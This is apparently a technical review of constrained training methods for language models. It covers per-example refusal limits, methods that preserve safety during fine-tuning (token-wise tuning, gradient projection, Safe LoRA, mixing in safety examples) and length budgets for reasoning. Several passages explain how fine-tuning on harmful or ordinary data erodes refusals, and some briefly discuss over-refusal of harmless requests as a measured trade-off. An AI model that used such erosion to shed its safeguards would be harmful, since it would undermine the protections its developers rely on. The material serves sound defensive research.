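The reference model π₀ is helpful but unsafe, so staying close to it on safe prompts preserves helpfulness. The floor ε₁ makes the model likely to refuse unsafe requests, and the ceiling ε₂ keeps it from refusing safe ones.

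Unlike Safe RLHF, this method can set a limit for every example and needs no reward model, cost model or sampled answers. This is because the refusal is a fixed piece of text in the training data, and computing its probability takes a single pass through the network.

In practice, the limits apply to the refusal's average log-probability per token. One floor used in the experiments was −0.24, or about 79% per token, and the ceiling was −2, or about 14%. A 20-token refusal at that floor has a total probability of 0.8%, so the floor doesn't guarantee that particular refusal. It makes refusing likely in general, and only a test on generated answers can show how likely.

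Let gᵢ be the amount by which example i exceeds its limit, negative if it is within the limit. The ordinary Lagrangian would use a separate multiplier λᵢ for each example and add λᵢgᵢ to the loss. Hard examples end up with large multipliers and easy examples with small or zero ones, as in the ten-prompt example.

### Why the squared term helps

Hounie and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian instead, which adds for each example

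α · max(0, gᵢ + λᵢ/(2α))² − λᵢ²/(4α),

where α is a fixed positive number. When the bracket is positive, this works out to λᵢgᵢ + αgᵢ², the ordinary term plus a squared one. When the example is far enough within its limit, the expression is constant and has no effect on the model.

The earlier problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε shows what the squared term does. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6 and the multiplier is 0.577. But cos x + 0.577 sin x has its maximum at π/6, so minimising it leads away from the solution. The squared term bends upwards and corrects this if α is large enough. With α = 3, it outweighs the downward bend of the other two terms, and the minimum between 0 and π/2 is at π/6. With α = 1, π/6 is only a local minimum, because the value at π/2 is lower.

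Language models may not need this correction, because the problem Hounie and colleagues pose is non-convex only in the network's parameters, as is the problem with an average constraint.

The evidence for the squared term comes from a different task, in which a small text encoder ranks passages by relevance to a query. The augmented version achieved a ranking score of 0.743 out of 1, compared with 0.711 for the ordinary one. The ordinary version dropped to 0.488 with a poorly chosen multiplier step size, while the augmented one stayed above 0.72 over a hundredfold range of step sizes. Changing α from 1 to 1,000 made almost no difference. This fits Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien's finding that the augmented Lagrangian damps oscillation, and easier tuning may be its main benefit here too.

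### Relaxing the limits that cost most

Some limits may be impossible to meet, or meeting them may worsen the objective too much. Hounie and colleagues therefore let training loosen each limit by its own amount uᵢ ≥ 0, and add the average of βuᵢ² to the loss. (Here β sets the penalty for loosening, not the weight on the KL divergence.) At the solution, uᵢ = λᵢ/(2β), so training loosens the hardest limits most. A large β recovers the strict limits.

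In the ten-prompt example with β = 5, the permitted 10% becomes 16% for the ordinary prompts and 22% for the hard one. With β = 50, both are about 11%. A drawback is that the relaxation loosens every limit that affects the solution, not just the hard prompt's.

Training never has to compute uᵢ. Its effect is to rescale α and the multipliers and to add a term that shrinks each multiplier. This term stops a multiplier from growing indefinitely when its example's constraint cannot be met. Because enough relaxation makes any model feasible, Hounie and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the augmented dual problem has the same optimal value as the relaxed training problem.

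### Results

For the safety experiment, Hounie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on 1,000 long instruction examples and used the result as the reference model. The roughly 12,000 unsafe prompts came from BeaverTails and covered three categories: violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violation.

On test prompts, the 95% CVaR of the violations was 0.09 with pointwise constraints, 0.31 with an average constraint and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. Pointwise constraints also gave the lowest mean KL divergence from the reference model, at 0.19 compared with 0.38 for the average constraint and 1.9 for the fixed penalty, so they didn't reduce the worst violations by sacrificing the objective.

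The next table shows how helpful and harmless the models were. Helpfulness is the win rate against the reference model on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, judged by GPT-5.1 and corrected for answer length. The harmless column uses the Safe RLHF cost model on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Model | Win rate | Refuses unsafe prompts | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50.0% | 0% | 29.9% |
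| SafeDPO, safest setting | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Average constraint, loose | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average constraint, medium | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average constraint, strict | 41.2% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Pointwise constraints | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Pointwise, relaxed with β = 20 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Pointwise, relaxed with β = 5 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

When refusal is practically complete, pointwise constraints lower the win rate by 5 points and the average constraint lowers it by almost 9. The advantage of pointwise constraints is unclear at lower levels of safety. The relaxed model with β = 20 and the model with the medium average constraint refuse about equally often. The relaxed model is more helpful, but the average-constraint model gives more harmless answers.

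Hounie and colleagues attribute the difference at full refusal to the average-constrained model drifting further from the reference. But they report the average-constrained model's KL divergence as 5 in one table and 0.17 in another. If 0.17 is right, it drifted barely further than the pointwise model, which had a divergence of 0.15, and drift doesn't explain the difference.

The multipliers may have contributed little in the safety runs. When an example exceeds its limit by g, the gradient of its constraint is weighted by λ + 2αg, where λ is the multiplier and 2αg comes from the squared penalty. The safety runs used α = 1,000, a multiplier step size of 1 and ten passes through the data. If an example stayed 0.1 over its limit throughout and its multiplier started near zero, the multiplier would grow to only about 1, while the squared term contributed 200. With these settings, the method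 seems to have worked mostly as a squared penalty on each example's violation. Hounie and colleagues didn't test such a penalty on its own, though it would be simpler to run.

An answer counts as a refusal here if it starts with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". An answer that apologises and then helps would pass, like the partly harmful answers in Safe RLHF, but the high share of harmless answers suggests that this was rare. The results don't show how the model treats harmless requests that sound dangerous.

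Pointwise constraints also gave more even results in tool calling. A model with 1 billion parameters had to choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information, saying that it couldn't help and answering directly. Direct answers counted as hallucinations. With the average constraint, the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 87 for recognising impossible requests but only 60 for asking for information. With pointwise constraints, the scores were 79 and 77, and overall accuracy rose from 72% to 80%. SimPO, a standard preference method, reached 79% accuracy.

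These results all come from one preprint with models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the method's developers trained the competing methods themselves. Pointwise limits look promising, but another group needs to replicate the results on a newer model.

### What per-example limits cost

The multipliers require few computing resources. Those for 12,000 examples take up about 50 kilobytes and can stay outside the GPU's memory until their batch comes up. In the ranking task, an epoch took about 15 minutes with any of the methods.

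Mislabelled examples are a more serious problem. One wrong label among thousands has little influence under an average constraint, but under pointwise constraints the penalty on that example keeps growing until the model fits the wrong label. To reduce labelling errors, Hounie and colleagues kept only BeaverTails examples with more than two annotators who all agreed. A team with too few labels per example to filter this strictly could instead have people recheck the examples with the largest multipliers, which include both hard examples and labelling errors.

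*CompassDPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach to high-loss examples, limiting their influence instead of concentrating on them. It weakens updates in which a few such examples dominate the batch, as well as updates that conflict with the direction in which the model is becoming safer. On average, it had the lowest attack success rate among the DPO variants tested. The gains from both approaches are believable, because a high loss can mean either a difficult prompt or a bad label. The right choice depends on which is more common in the data.

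Strict limits are also more likely to be infeasible. If the same request is labeled safe in one example and unsafe in another, no model can keep its refusal probability both below the ceiling for safe requests and above the floor for unsafe ones, so that single pair makes the whole problem infeasible. Relaxing the limits keeps the multipliers from growing without bound, but the guarantee no longer holds for the conflicting examples.

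"Every prompt" here means every prompt in the training data. Hounie and colleagues don't prove that limits met on those prompts also hold on new ones, and in one experiment the limits didn't carry over. When they trained Llama-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, pointwise constraints changed the probabilities of unsafe answers on the training prompts but barely changed them on the test prompts. They then switched to BeaverTails, so the good results above come from a dataset on which the method was already known to generalise better. In another experiment, a model trained with pointwise constraints ranked 5% more training pairs correctly than one trained with SimPO, but no more test pairs.

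Overfitting also occurs without pointwise limits. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as severe in ordinary DPO safety training, and traces it to models learning one answer in a pair better than the other. Pointwise limits may well make it worse, because training continues until the model fits even the least typical training prompts, which it can do by memorising them. Prompts written by attackers will differ from the training data even more than an ordinary test set does.

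## Keeping a model safe while training it on a new task

A model that refuses harmful requests can start answering them after further training, even on harmless data. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations. Its summaries improved, but the share of harmful instructions it followed rose from 1.5% to 23.4%.

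Here the new task is the objective and the model's existing safety is the constraint:

minimise L_task(θ), subject to L_safe(θ) − L_safe(θ₀) ≤ ε.

θ₀ stands for the original weights, L_task is the loss on the new data, and L_safe is the loss on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. L_safe rises when those safe answers become less likely. The limit is relative to the original model, so it can't repair a model that was unsafe to begin with.

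Some methods restrict the model's outputs by keeping certain probabilities close to their original values or within fixed bounds, as with the refusal limits of Hounie and colleagues. Others restrict how much the weights change. Both kinds work only if whoever trains the model chooses to use them. A company that fine-tunes its own model on customers' data can do so, but someone who downloads the weights can train without them.

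### Holding the first words in place

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. That fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", so the base model could already continue a refusal once it was given the opening. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the opening tokens most, so a small amount can undo the refusals.

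Their token-wise objective therefore holds the opening close to the original model π₀. For a training answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ log[ π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ] ),

where βₜ sets the strength of the restriction at position t. The gradient for each token is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

wₜ = 2σ( −βₜ log(π/π₀) ).

This weight is 1 at the start of training. Once a token has become ten times as likely as in the original model, the weight is 0.02 if βₜ = 2 but 0.89 if βₜ = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The KL term in RLHF, by contrast, has one coefficient for the whole answer.

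The experiments cover two models and three tasks, with GPT-4 judging harm. The task score is overlap with reference answers for summaries and database queries, and accuracy for maths.

| Model | New task | Harmful: original | Harmful: ordinary tuning | Harmful: token-wise | Task: original | Task: ordinary tuning | Task: token-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
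| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Maths | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Summaries | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Database queries | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Maths | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

Token-wise tuning clearly helped Llama on the first two tasks. In maths, it avoided 1.3 points of harm but reduced the improvement in accuracy by a quarter. Gemma lost almost no safety on these tasks, so there was little loss to prevent. When the new data consisted of harmful examples, token-wise tuning kept Llama's harm rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary tuning. The method would probably suit classification less well, because the restricted tokens may be the entire answer.

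Although Qi and colleagues call the objective constrained, it has no threshold and wₜ never reaches zero, so the opening can keep drifting for as long as training continues. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that the protection deteriorated sharply at higher learning rates on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, probably because wₜ falls only after the probabilities have moved, so a large step can do damage before the restriction takes effect. Token-wise tuning only partially protected the models when harmful examples were mixed into an ordinary instruction dataset. The adaptive regularisation proposed in the same paper kept attack success between 1% and 9%.

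Safety training that affects later parts of the answer may also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of DPO that, between tokens 20 and 100, suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

### Removing the part of an update that reduces safety

Methods that restrict the weights mostly rely on projection, which removes part of an update and keeps the rest. Take a model with only two weights. The gradient of the task loss is g = (3, −4), and the gradient of the safety loss is s = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A training step of size 0.1 moves the weights by −0.1g, or (−0.3, 0.4). This lowers the task loss by about 2.50 but raises the safety loss by about 0.14, because g·s = −1.4. Projection subtracts the part of g that lies along s:

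g′ = g − (g·s)s = (3, −4) + 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.84, −2.88).

Because g′·s = 0, the step leaves the safety loss unchanged to a first approximation, but it still lowers the task loss by about 2.30. If g were (−3, −4), exactly opposite to s, g′ would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that step.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use this idea in safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). At each step they compute the safety gradient from a single refusal example, and they project only if g·s is negative. They remove about ten directions for each weight matrix rather than one. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten directions held 85% of the safety gradient's squared size but only 45% of the maths gradient's, so removing them harms performance on the task relatively little.

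Ordinary fine-tuning on maths raised this model's harm rate from 1.5% to 7.6%, while fine-tuning with SPF lowered it to zero. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 84.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 84.7% with SPF. For database queries, the harm rate was 28.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and zero with SPF, and the task scores were 98.3 and 98.0 respectively.

SPF made some models safer than they were before training. Training on maths with SPF cut Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3's harmful answers from 23.6% to 1.8%. The paper's explanation is that SPF blocks updates that reduce safety but lets through those that happen to improve it. That is plausible, but the improvement is surprisingly large for maths training. If a model had begun to refuse harmless requests, the scores in maths, database queries and general knowledge wouldn't reveal it.

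The safety loss can still rise because its gradient changes as the weights move. The SPF paper proves that one step of size η raises it by at most (Lη²/2)‖g′‖², where L bounds how fast the safety gradient changes. This limit grows with the square of the step size, so several small steps are safer than one large step. With L = 1 in the two-weight example, the limit is 0.115 for a step of 0.1. Ten steps of 0.01 cover the same distance, but their limits add up to only 0.0115 if each step uses a fresh projection against the current safety gradient and the projected gradient stays the same length.

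This proof assumes plain gradient descent and a projection that removes the whole safety gradient. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. AdamW's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so even after projection, when the gradient is g′, the weights would move by roughly (−η, η), which raises the safety loss by 0.2η.

### Adding a threshold

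Projection alone has no safety limit. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, add one. Let h be the amount by which the model exceeds the limit, negative if it is within it, and let s now be the gradient of h. The corrected direction is −g − λs, with

λ = max(0, (κh − g·s)/‖s‖²),

where κ sets how quickly the model must return to the limit. With κ = 1 in the two-weight example, λ is 1.4 at the limit, which gives the same projection as before. One unit inside the limit, λ drops to 0.4 and the step may reduce safety a little. If the model exceeds the limit by 0.6, λ is 2 and the step restores some safety. The formula recomputes this multiplier at every step, so it doesn't build up and overshoot like the multipliers in Safe RLHF.

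The limit allows the log-probability of the safe answer to drop by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of safety examples. Training can't use this count directly because it has no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab instead require the mean of max(0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1)) to be at most 0.05, where Δ is an example's drop. This simplifies to requiring the mean of max(0, Δ) to be at most 0.005, so the constraint used in practice is a strict version of the rectified average in RePO.

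They report better results than seven earlier defences on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen 3.5 models, even when half of the new data was harmful examples. But the safety examples, the harmful training data and the test prompts all came from BeaverTails, so the results give little evidence about kinds of harm outside that dataset.

*SPARD* (2026) describes a similar method, which takes the task step first and then projects if the safety loss exceeds a threshold. The paper claims to guarantee feasibility, but the projection enforces this threshold only to a first approximation.

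### Protecting abilities during safety training

The same technique can also protect a model's general abilities during safety training. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their method, NSPO, preserves each layer's output for chosen inputs. A layer multiplies its input k by a weight matrix W, so a change D in the weights leaves the output unchanged if Dk = 0.

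Niu and colleagues run 1,000 examples of everyday questions, maths and code through the model and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. They then find the directions in which these inputs have almost no component, which are the eigenvectors of KKᵀ with eigenvalues close to zero. They replace the safety gradient G with GUUᵀ, where the columns of U are these eigenvectors. If (0.6, 0.8) were the only protected input, a gradient of (3, −4) would again become (3.84, −2.88), and its product with the input would be zero.

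They trained two models on 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, using GRPO without its KL term.

| Model | Measure | Before | After NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers, HarmBench | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 34.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Maths accuracy (GSM8K) | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Win rate on ordinary instructions | 96.2% | 93.2% |
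| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Harmful answers, HarmBench | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths accuracy (GSM8K) | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Win rate on ordinary instructions | 94.4% | 94.3% |

Ordinary GRPO preserved abilities but produced a much less safe model. Removing the KL term made the model safe at the expense of its abilities. Protecting more inputs leaves fewer directions for safety training. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, abilities improved and safety declined. Collecting K from harmful prompts and refusals could in principle protect safety during task training, but these experiments don't test that.

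### Correcting the weights after training

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes correcting the model's weights after fine-tuning. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small update ΔW to add to them. For each layer, Safe LoRA takes the difference V between the weights of the safety-trained model and those of its base model, and uses it to compute C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If ΔW points in a very different direction from CΔW, the method replaces ΔW with CΔW. This is meant to keep only the part of the update that lies in the directions used by the original safety training. The method needs no safety data or further training.

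This explanation has a problem when V is square and invertible, as the difference between two trained square matrices normally is, because C is then the identity matrix and changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster version, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which isn't a true projection. This version multiplies an update by ‖V‖/n, averaged over all directions, where n is the width of the matrix (4,096 in Llama-2-7B's attention layers). It may therefore remove most of the update, returning those layers close to their original weights.

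The results fit the idea that Safe LoRA mainly undoes the fine-tuning update in the layers it corrects. After training on harmful examples alone, with every adapted layer corrected, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 3.0% of harmful requests, the same as the original model. Its general quality score was 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 originally. When the training data was dialogue summaries with some harmful examples mixed in, correcting about 11% of the layers reduced non-refusals from 45.5% to 8.8%. The summary score was 34.0 before fine-tuning, 50.7 after fine-tuning without the correction, and 49.8 with it. So Safe LoRA can be useful even if it mainly undoes the update in a few layers. Deleting the updates in those layers and comparing the results would be a simple way to check whether it does.

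### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest alternative is to add harmful prompts with safe answers to the new data and minimise

a · L_safe + (1 − a) · L_task.

This is a fixed penalty with weight a, and it requires no change to the training code. Developers rarely publish their original safety data, so *GR-SAP* (2026) instead uses the original model's answers to a set of prompts as the safety examples.

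Hsu and colleagues compared mixing with Safe LoRA. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse a harmful request, meaning that its reply contained no refusal phrase.

| Model | New data | Ordinary LoRA | Ten safety examples mixed in | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful examples only | 95.8% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries and harmful examples | 45.5% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
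| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Summaries and harmful examples | 20.6% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50,000 ordinary instructions | 86.7% | 80.0% | 6.7% |

Mixing did about as well as Safe LoRA on the small datasets but failed on the large one, where the ten mixed-in examples were only 0.02% of 50,000. Earlier work on mixing recommended about 3%, or 1,500 examples, so the last row shows the effect of too few examples rather than a general failure of mixing.

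For a more serious test, Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for longer and measured harm after 5, 10 and 20 passes through the new data. They also tested Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal.

| New data | Protection | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | None | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
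| Harmful examples | Mixing | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
| Harmful examples | Recovery examples | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |
| Maths | None | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Maths | Mixing | 4.5% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Maths | Recovery examples | 2.9% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

After 20 passes through the maths data, mixing offered almost no protection, while SPF's harm rate stayed near zero throughout. In a separate test that trained on maths and harmful examples together, 29.4% of answers were harmful and maths accuracy was 82.7% when 1,000 safety examples were mixed in. The corresponding figures were 1.5% and 83.6% with recovery examples, and 0% and 84.7% with SPF. SPF's developers ran all of these comparisons, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

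For a short run on trusted data, mixing in safety examples is a sensible first choice, provided their number grows with the dataset. Projection during training has better evidence for long runs and for customer data that may contain harmful examples. Token-wise tuning suits a team that has no safety data but can keep the learning rate low, and Safe LoRA suits a model that is already fine-tuned. The methods can also be combined. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), for example, describes a defence for code generation that anchors the start of the response and trains on complete refusals.

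## Holding answers to a length budget

Length is easier to constrain than harm because a program can count an answer's tokens exactly, while limits on harm depend on labels or learned scores, which can be wrong. A limit of 2,000 tokens also means the same thing in every project that uses the same tokenizer.

Developers need such limits partly because training tends to lengthen answers. Reward models often score longer answers higher because the people who compare answers often prefer them, and RLHF then trains the model to pad its answers. GRPO adds a bias toward long wrong answers because its usual loss averages over the tokens of each answer. Each token of a wrong 4,000-token answer is penalized only a quarter as much as each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer.

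The larger expense comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, used about 15,200 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard school-competition problems. Generating those tokens takes time and money, and many are unnecessary. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question and found that the longest correct answers were two to three times as long as the shortest.

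### L3Ms: a barrier around the mean length

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, keep the supervised fine-tuning loss as the objective and add a range for the mean length:

minimise E[−log π(y|x) / |y|], subject to a ≤ E[|y′|] ≤ b.

Here y is an answer from the training data, y′ is an answer the model writes, and |y| is the number of tokens in y. The supervised loss already keeps the model on task, so this method doesn't need a KL term or a reference model in memory.

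L3Ms enforce the limits with a logarithmic barrier instead of a learned multiplier. Let g be the amount by which the mean exceeds a limit, so that g is negative when the model is within it. The plain barrier adds −μ log(−g) to the loss, where μ is a small positive number. This term changes little while the model is well inside the limit and rises to infinity as g approaches zero. At or beyond the limit it is undefined, because only positive numbers have real logarithms. Training with the plain barrier must therefore start from a model that already meets every limit, and a single step that reaches or passes a limit makes the loss undefined. A model that has not been fine-tuned is unlikely to give answers that average between 50 and 75 tokens.

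Dhillon and colleagues avoid this requirement by replacing the curve with a straight line near the limit and beyond it:

−μ log(−g) if g ≤ −μ², and g/μ + μ − μ log μ² otherwise.

The slope of the barrier plays the part of a multiplier. With two limits, each gets the weight

λ = μ / (2 · max(−g, μ²)).

Suppose the upper limit is 100 tokens and μ = 1. A model that averages 90 tokens gets a weight of 0.05, and one that averages 110 gets 0.5. If μ falls to 0.01, the weights become 0.0005 and 50, so the barrier hardly affects the first model but strongly penalizes the second.

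Training lowers μ gradually, from 1 to 10⁻⁶ over one pass through the data. μ starts large because a tiny initial value would make training unstable, and it then falls because a large final value would leave the model needlessly far inside the limit. In the three-answer example, where at most 10% of answers may be harmful, the barrier's optimum has 7.0% harmful answers at μ = 0.1 and 9.7% at μ = 0.01.

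By the end of training, the formula gives any violated limit a weight of 500,000. This weight never has its full effect, because a coin flip decides whether each training step works on the loss or the limits, and the two gradients are clipped separately. Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of barriers doesn't guarantee convergence for a network trained this way.

They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 340,000 examples from UltraChat, a set of instructional conversations.

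| Allowed mean length (tokens) | Measured mean length | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 121.6 | 0.805 |
| 50–75 | 64.4 | 0.807 |
| 75–100 | 88.2 | 0.808 |
| 100–125 | 111.7 | 0.810 |
| 125–150 | 126.5 | 0.809 |

All the means are within their ranges, as they were for four narrower ranges, each 12.5 tokens wide. The differences between the losses (which the paper calls perplexities) are small enough to be due to chance, given about 1,700 test examples. But the loss measures how well a model predicts the dataset's own answers, whatever their length, so it doesn't show whether the 64-token answers are good. The only evidence of their quality comes from two sample questions. When asked for the main types of macromolecule, for example, the short-answer model listed all four, and the long-answer model also explained what each one does.

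Dhillon and colleagues compared the barrier with a learned multiplier only for floors on helpfulness and harmlessness, not for length. In that comparison, the multiplier overshot the floors and was very sensitive to its learning rate. With both floors at 3, the loss was 0.822 with the multiplier and 0.814 with the barrier. This is weak evidence for the barrier, because the gap is small and a damped multiplier might have closed it.

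### LACONIC: a budget for reasoning

A reasoning model has to find its own route to an answer, so LACONIC replaces the supervised loss with a task reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise:

maximise E[r], subject to E[L] ≤ B,

where L is the length of an answer and B is the token budget. The limit applies to the mean over all prompts, so hard problems can use more tokens than easy ones. After each batch, the multiplier changes by

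λ ← λ + η(L̄ − B)/B,

where L̄ is the mean length in the batch, and λ must stay between zero and a cap. Suppose B = 2,000, η = 0.002 and λ = 0.050. If a batch averages 3,000 tokens, it is 50% over budget, and λ rises by 0.001 to 0.051. If the next batch averages 1,600 tokens, it is 20% under, and λ falls to 0.0506.

The policy's reward doesn't use the same quantity. It is

r − λ · max(0, (L − B)/B),

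so a correct 3,000-token answer earns 0.97 at λ = 0.051, and any correct answer within 2,000 tokens earns 1. This is the rectified cost from RePO, except that λ can fall again here because its update uses the plain mean.

Liu and colleagues clip the cost because the standard version rewards shortening answers that are already within the budget. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct without clipping, answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens and training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered, and its final scores nearly matched those of the clipped version. On DeepScaleR-1.5B, with a larger budget of B = 1,500, the unclipped version ended with answers of 3,281 tokens, compared with 2,119 for the clipped version.

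Clipping also stops the method from solving the stated problem exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected reward is at most B/L_max below the best possible, where B is the length budget and L_max is the longest answer allowed in training. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of about 4,000, this bound allows a shortfall of about 50 percentage points in accuracy, so it has little practical value.

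The main experiments start from DeepScaleR-1.5B, the DeepSeek model above after further reinforcement learning on mathematics. The averages cover the AIME 2024, MATH, Minerva and OlympiadBench benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 | 38.8% | 8,140 | 85.9% | 3,019 |
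| GRPO, no budget | 48.4% | 3,484 | 29.6% | 6,122 | 85.3% | 1,767 |
| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 34.8% | 3,976 | 85.6% | 1,556 |
| LACONIC, B = 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 | 31.2% | 3,803 | 84.8% | 1,516 |
| LACONIC, B = 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 | 29.6% | 3,458 | 84.4% | 1,353 |
| LACONIC, B = 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 | 28.1% | 2,665 | 83.8% | 1,049 |

At B = 2,000, LACONIC's answers are 52% shorter than the original model's, and accuracy falls by less than a point. But GRPO without a budget already shortens answers by 33%, because every run cut them off at about 4,000 tokens during training. LACONIC uses 29% fewer tokens than that GRPO run and is slightly more accurate.

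The average test length exceeds all four budgets, by 64% for the strictest. The multiplier brought the mean length close to the budget on the training prompts, but the tests allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, and the test average gives AIME's 30 difficult problems as much weight as all of MATH. On MATH alone, the mean length stays within three of the budgets and slightly exceeds the fourth. A team that needs a particular mean length in use should therefore train and test on the mix of prompts it expects to receive.

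Liu and colleagues also tested three fixed values of λ at a budget of 1,000 tokens. A λ of 0.001 gave 46.8% accuracy with 3,396 tokens, 0.01 gave 45.6% with 2,897, and 0.05 gave 41.5% with 1,528. The adaptive run reached 47.1% with 1,643. Three values are a coarse search, but the adaptive run was 5.6 points more accurate than the 0.05 run and used only 115 more tokens.

This result is somewhat better than the method's design would suggest. LACONIC standardises reward and penalty together, which cancels λ when all the answers to a prompt are correct, much as happened in Han's safety experiments. But answers became steadily shorter as the fixed weight rose, so the cancellation can't have been the dominant effect. Most of the shortening probably came from prompts that produced both right and wrong answers, where the penalty is weighed against correctness and its size therefore matters.

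### PALU: the smallest budget that keeps accuracy

Someone may know how accurate a model must be without knowing how many tokens that takes. PALU (performance-aware length updating), the method of Gao and colleagues, therefore swaps the objective and the constraint. For each question q, it aims to

minimise L, subject to R(θ, L, q) ≥ C,

where R is the share of correct answers when generation stops after L tokens, and C is a floor, which they set at 80%. The Lagrangian is L + λ(C − R). Solving it directly would require a multiplier, fresh estimates of R, and the derivative of R with respect to L. PALU approximates all three.

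The method takes R from the previous pass through the data, which avoids generating extra answers. It replaces the multiplier with a switch that shrinks a question's budget if the question meets the floor and otherwise returns the budget to the maximum of 16,000 tokens. The size of each cut depends on the spread of lengths among the correct answers. In the main experiment, each cut equals the gap between the lengths of the longest correct answer and the median one.

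Suppose a question has a budget of 3,200 tokens, and seven of its eight sampled answers are correct, with lengths of 900, 1,100, 1,300, 1,500, 1,800, 2,200 and 3,000. The pass rate is 88%, so the budget falls by 3,000 − 1,500, to 1,700. On the next pass, GRPO gives no reward to answers that haven't finished within 1,700 tokens, which teaches the model to finish sooner. If the model didn't adapt, only four of the eight answers would fit, the pass rate would be 50%, and the budget would go back to 16,000.

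With eight answers per question, the test is noisy. A model with a true success rate of 80% on a question has only an even chance of giving the seven correct answers needed. The floor is therefore more a rule for when to stop cutting the budget than a guarantee. Its main advantage is that questions the model often gets wrong keep the full budget.

Gao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 12,000 mathematics problems, which took about 1,100 GPU hours. Over five benchmarks, mean length fell from 10,280 tokens to 3,537, and accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. (The 15% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to the starting accuracy.)

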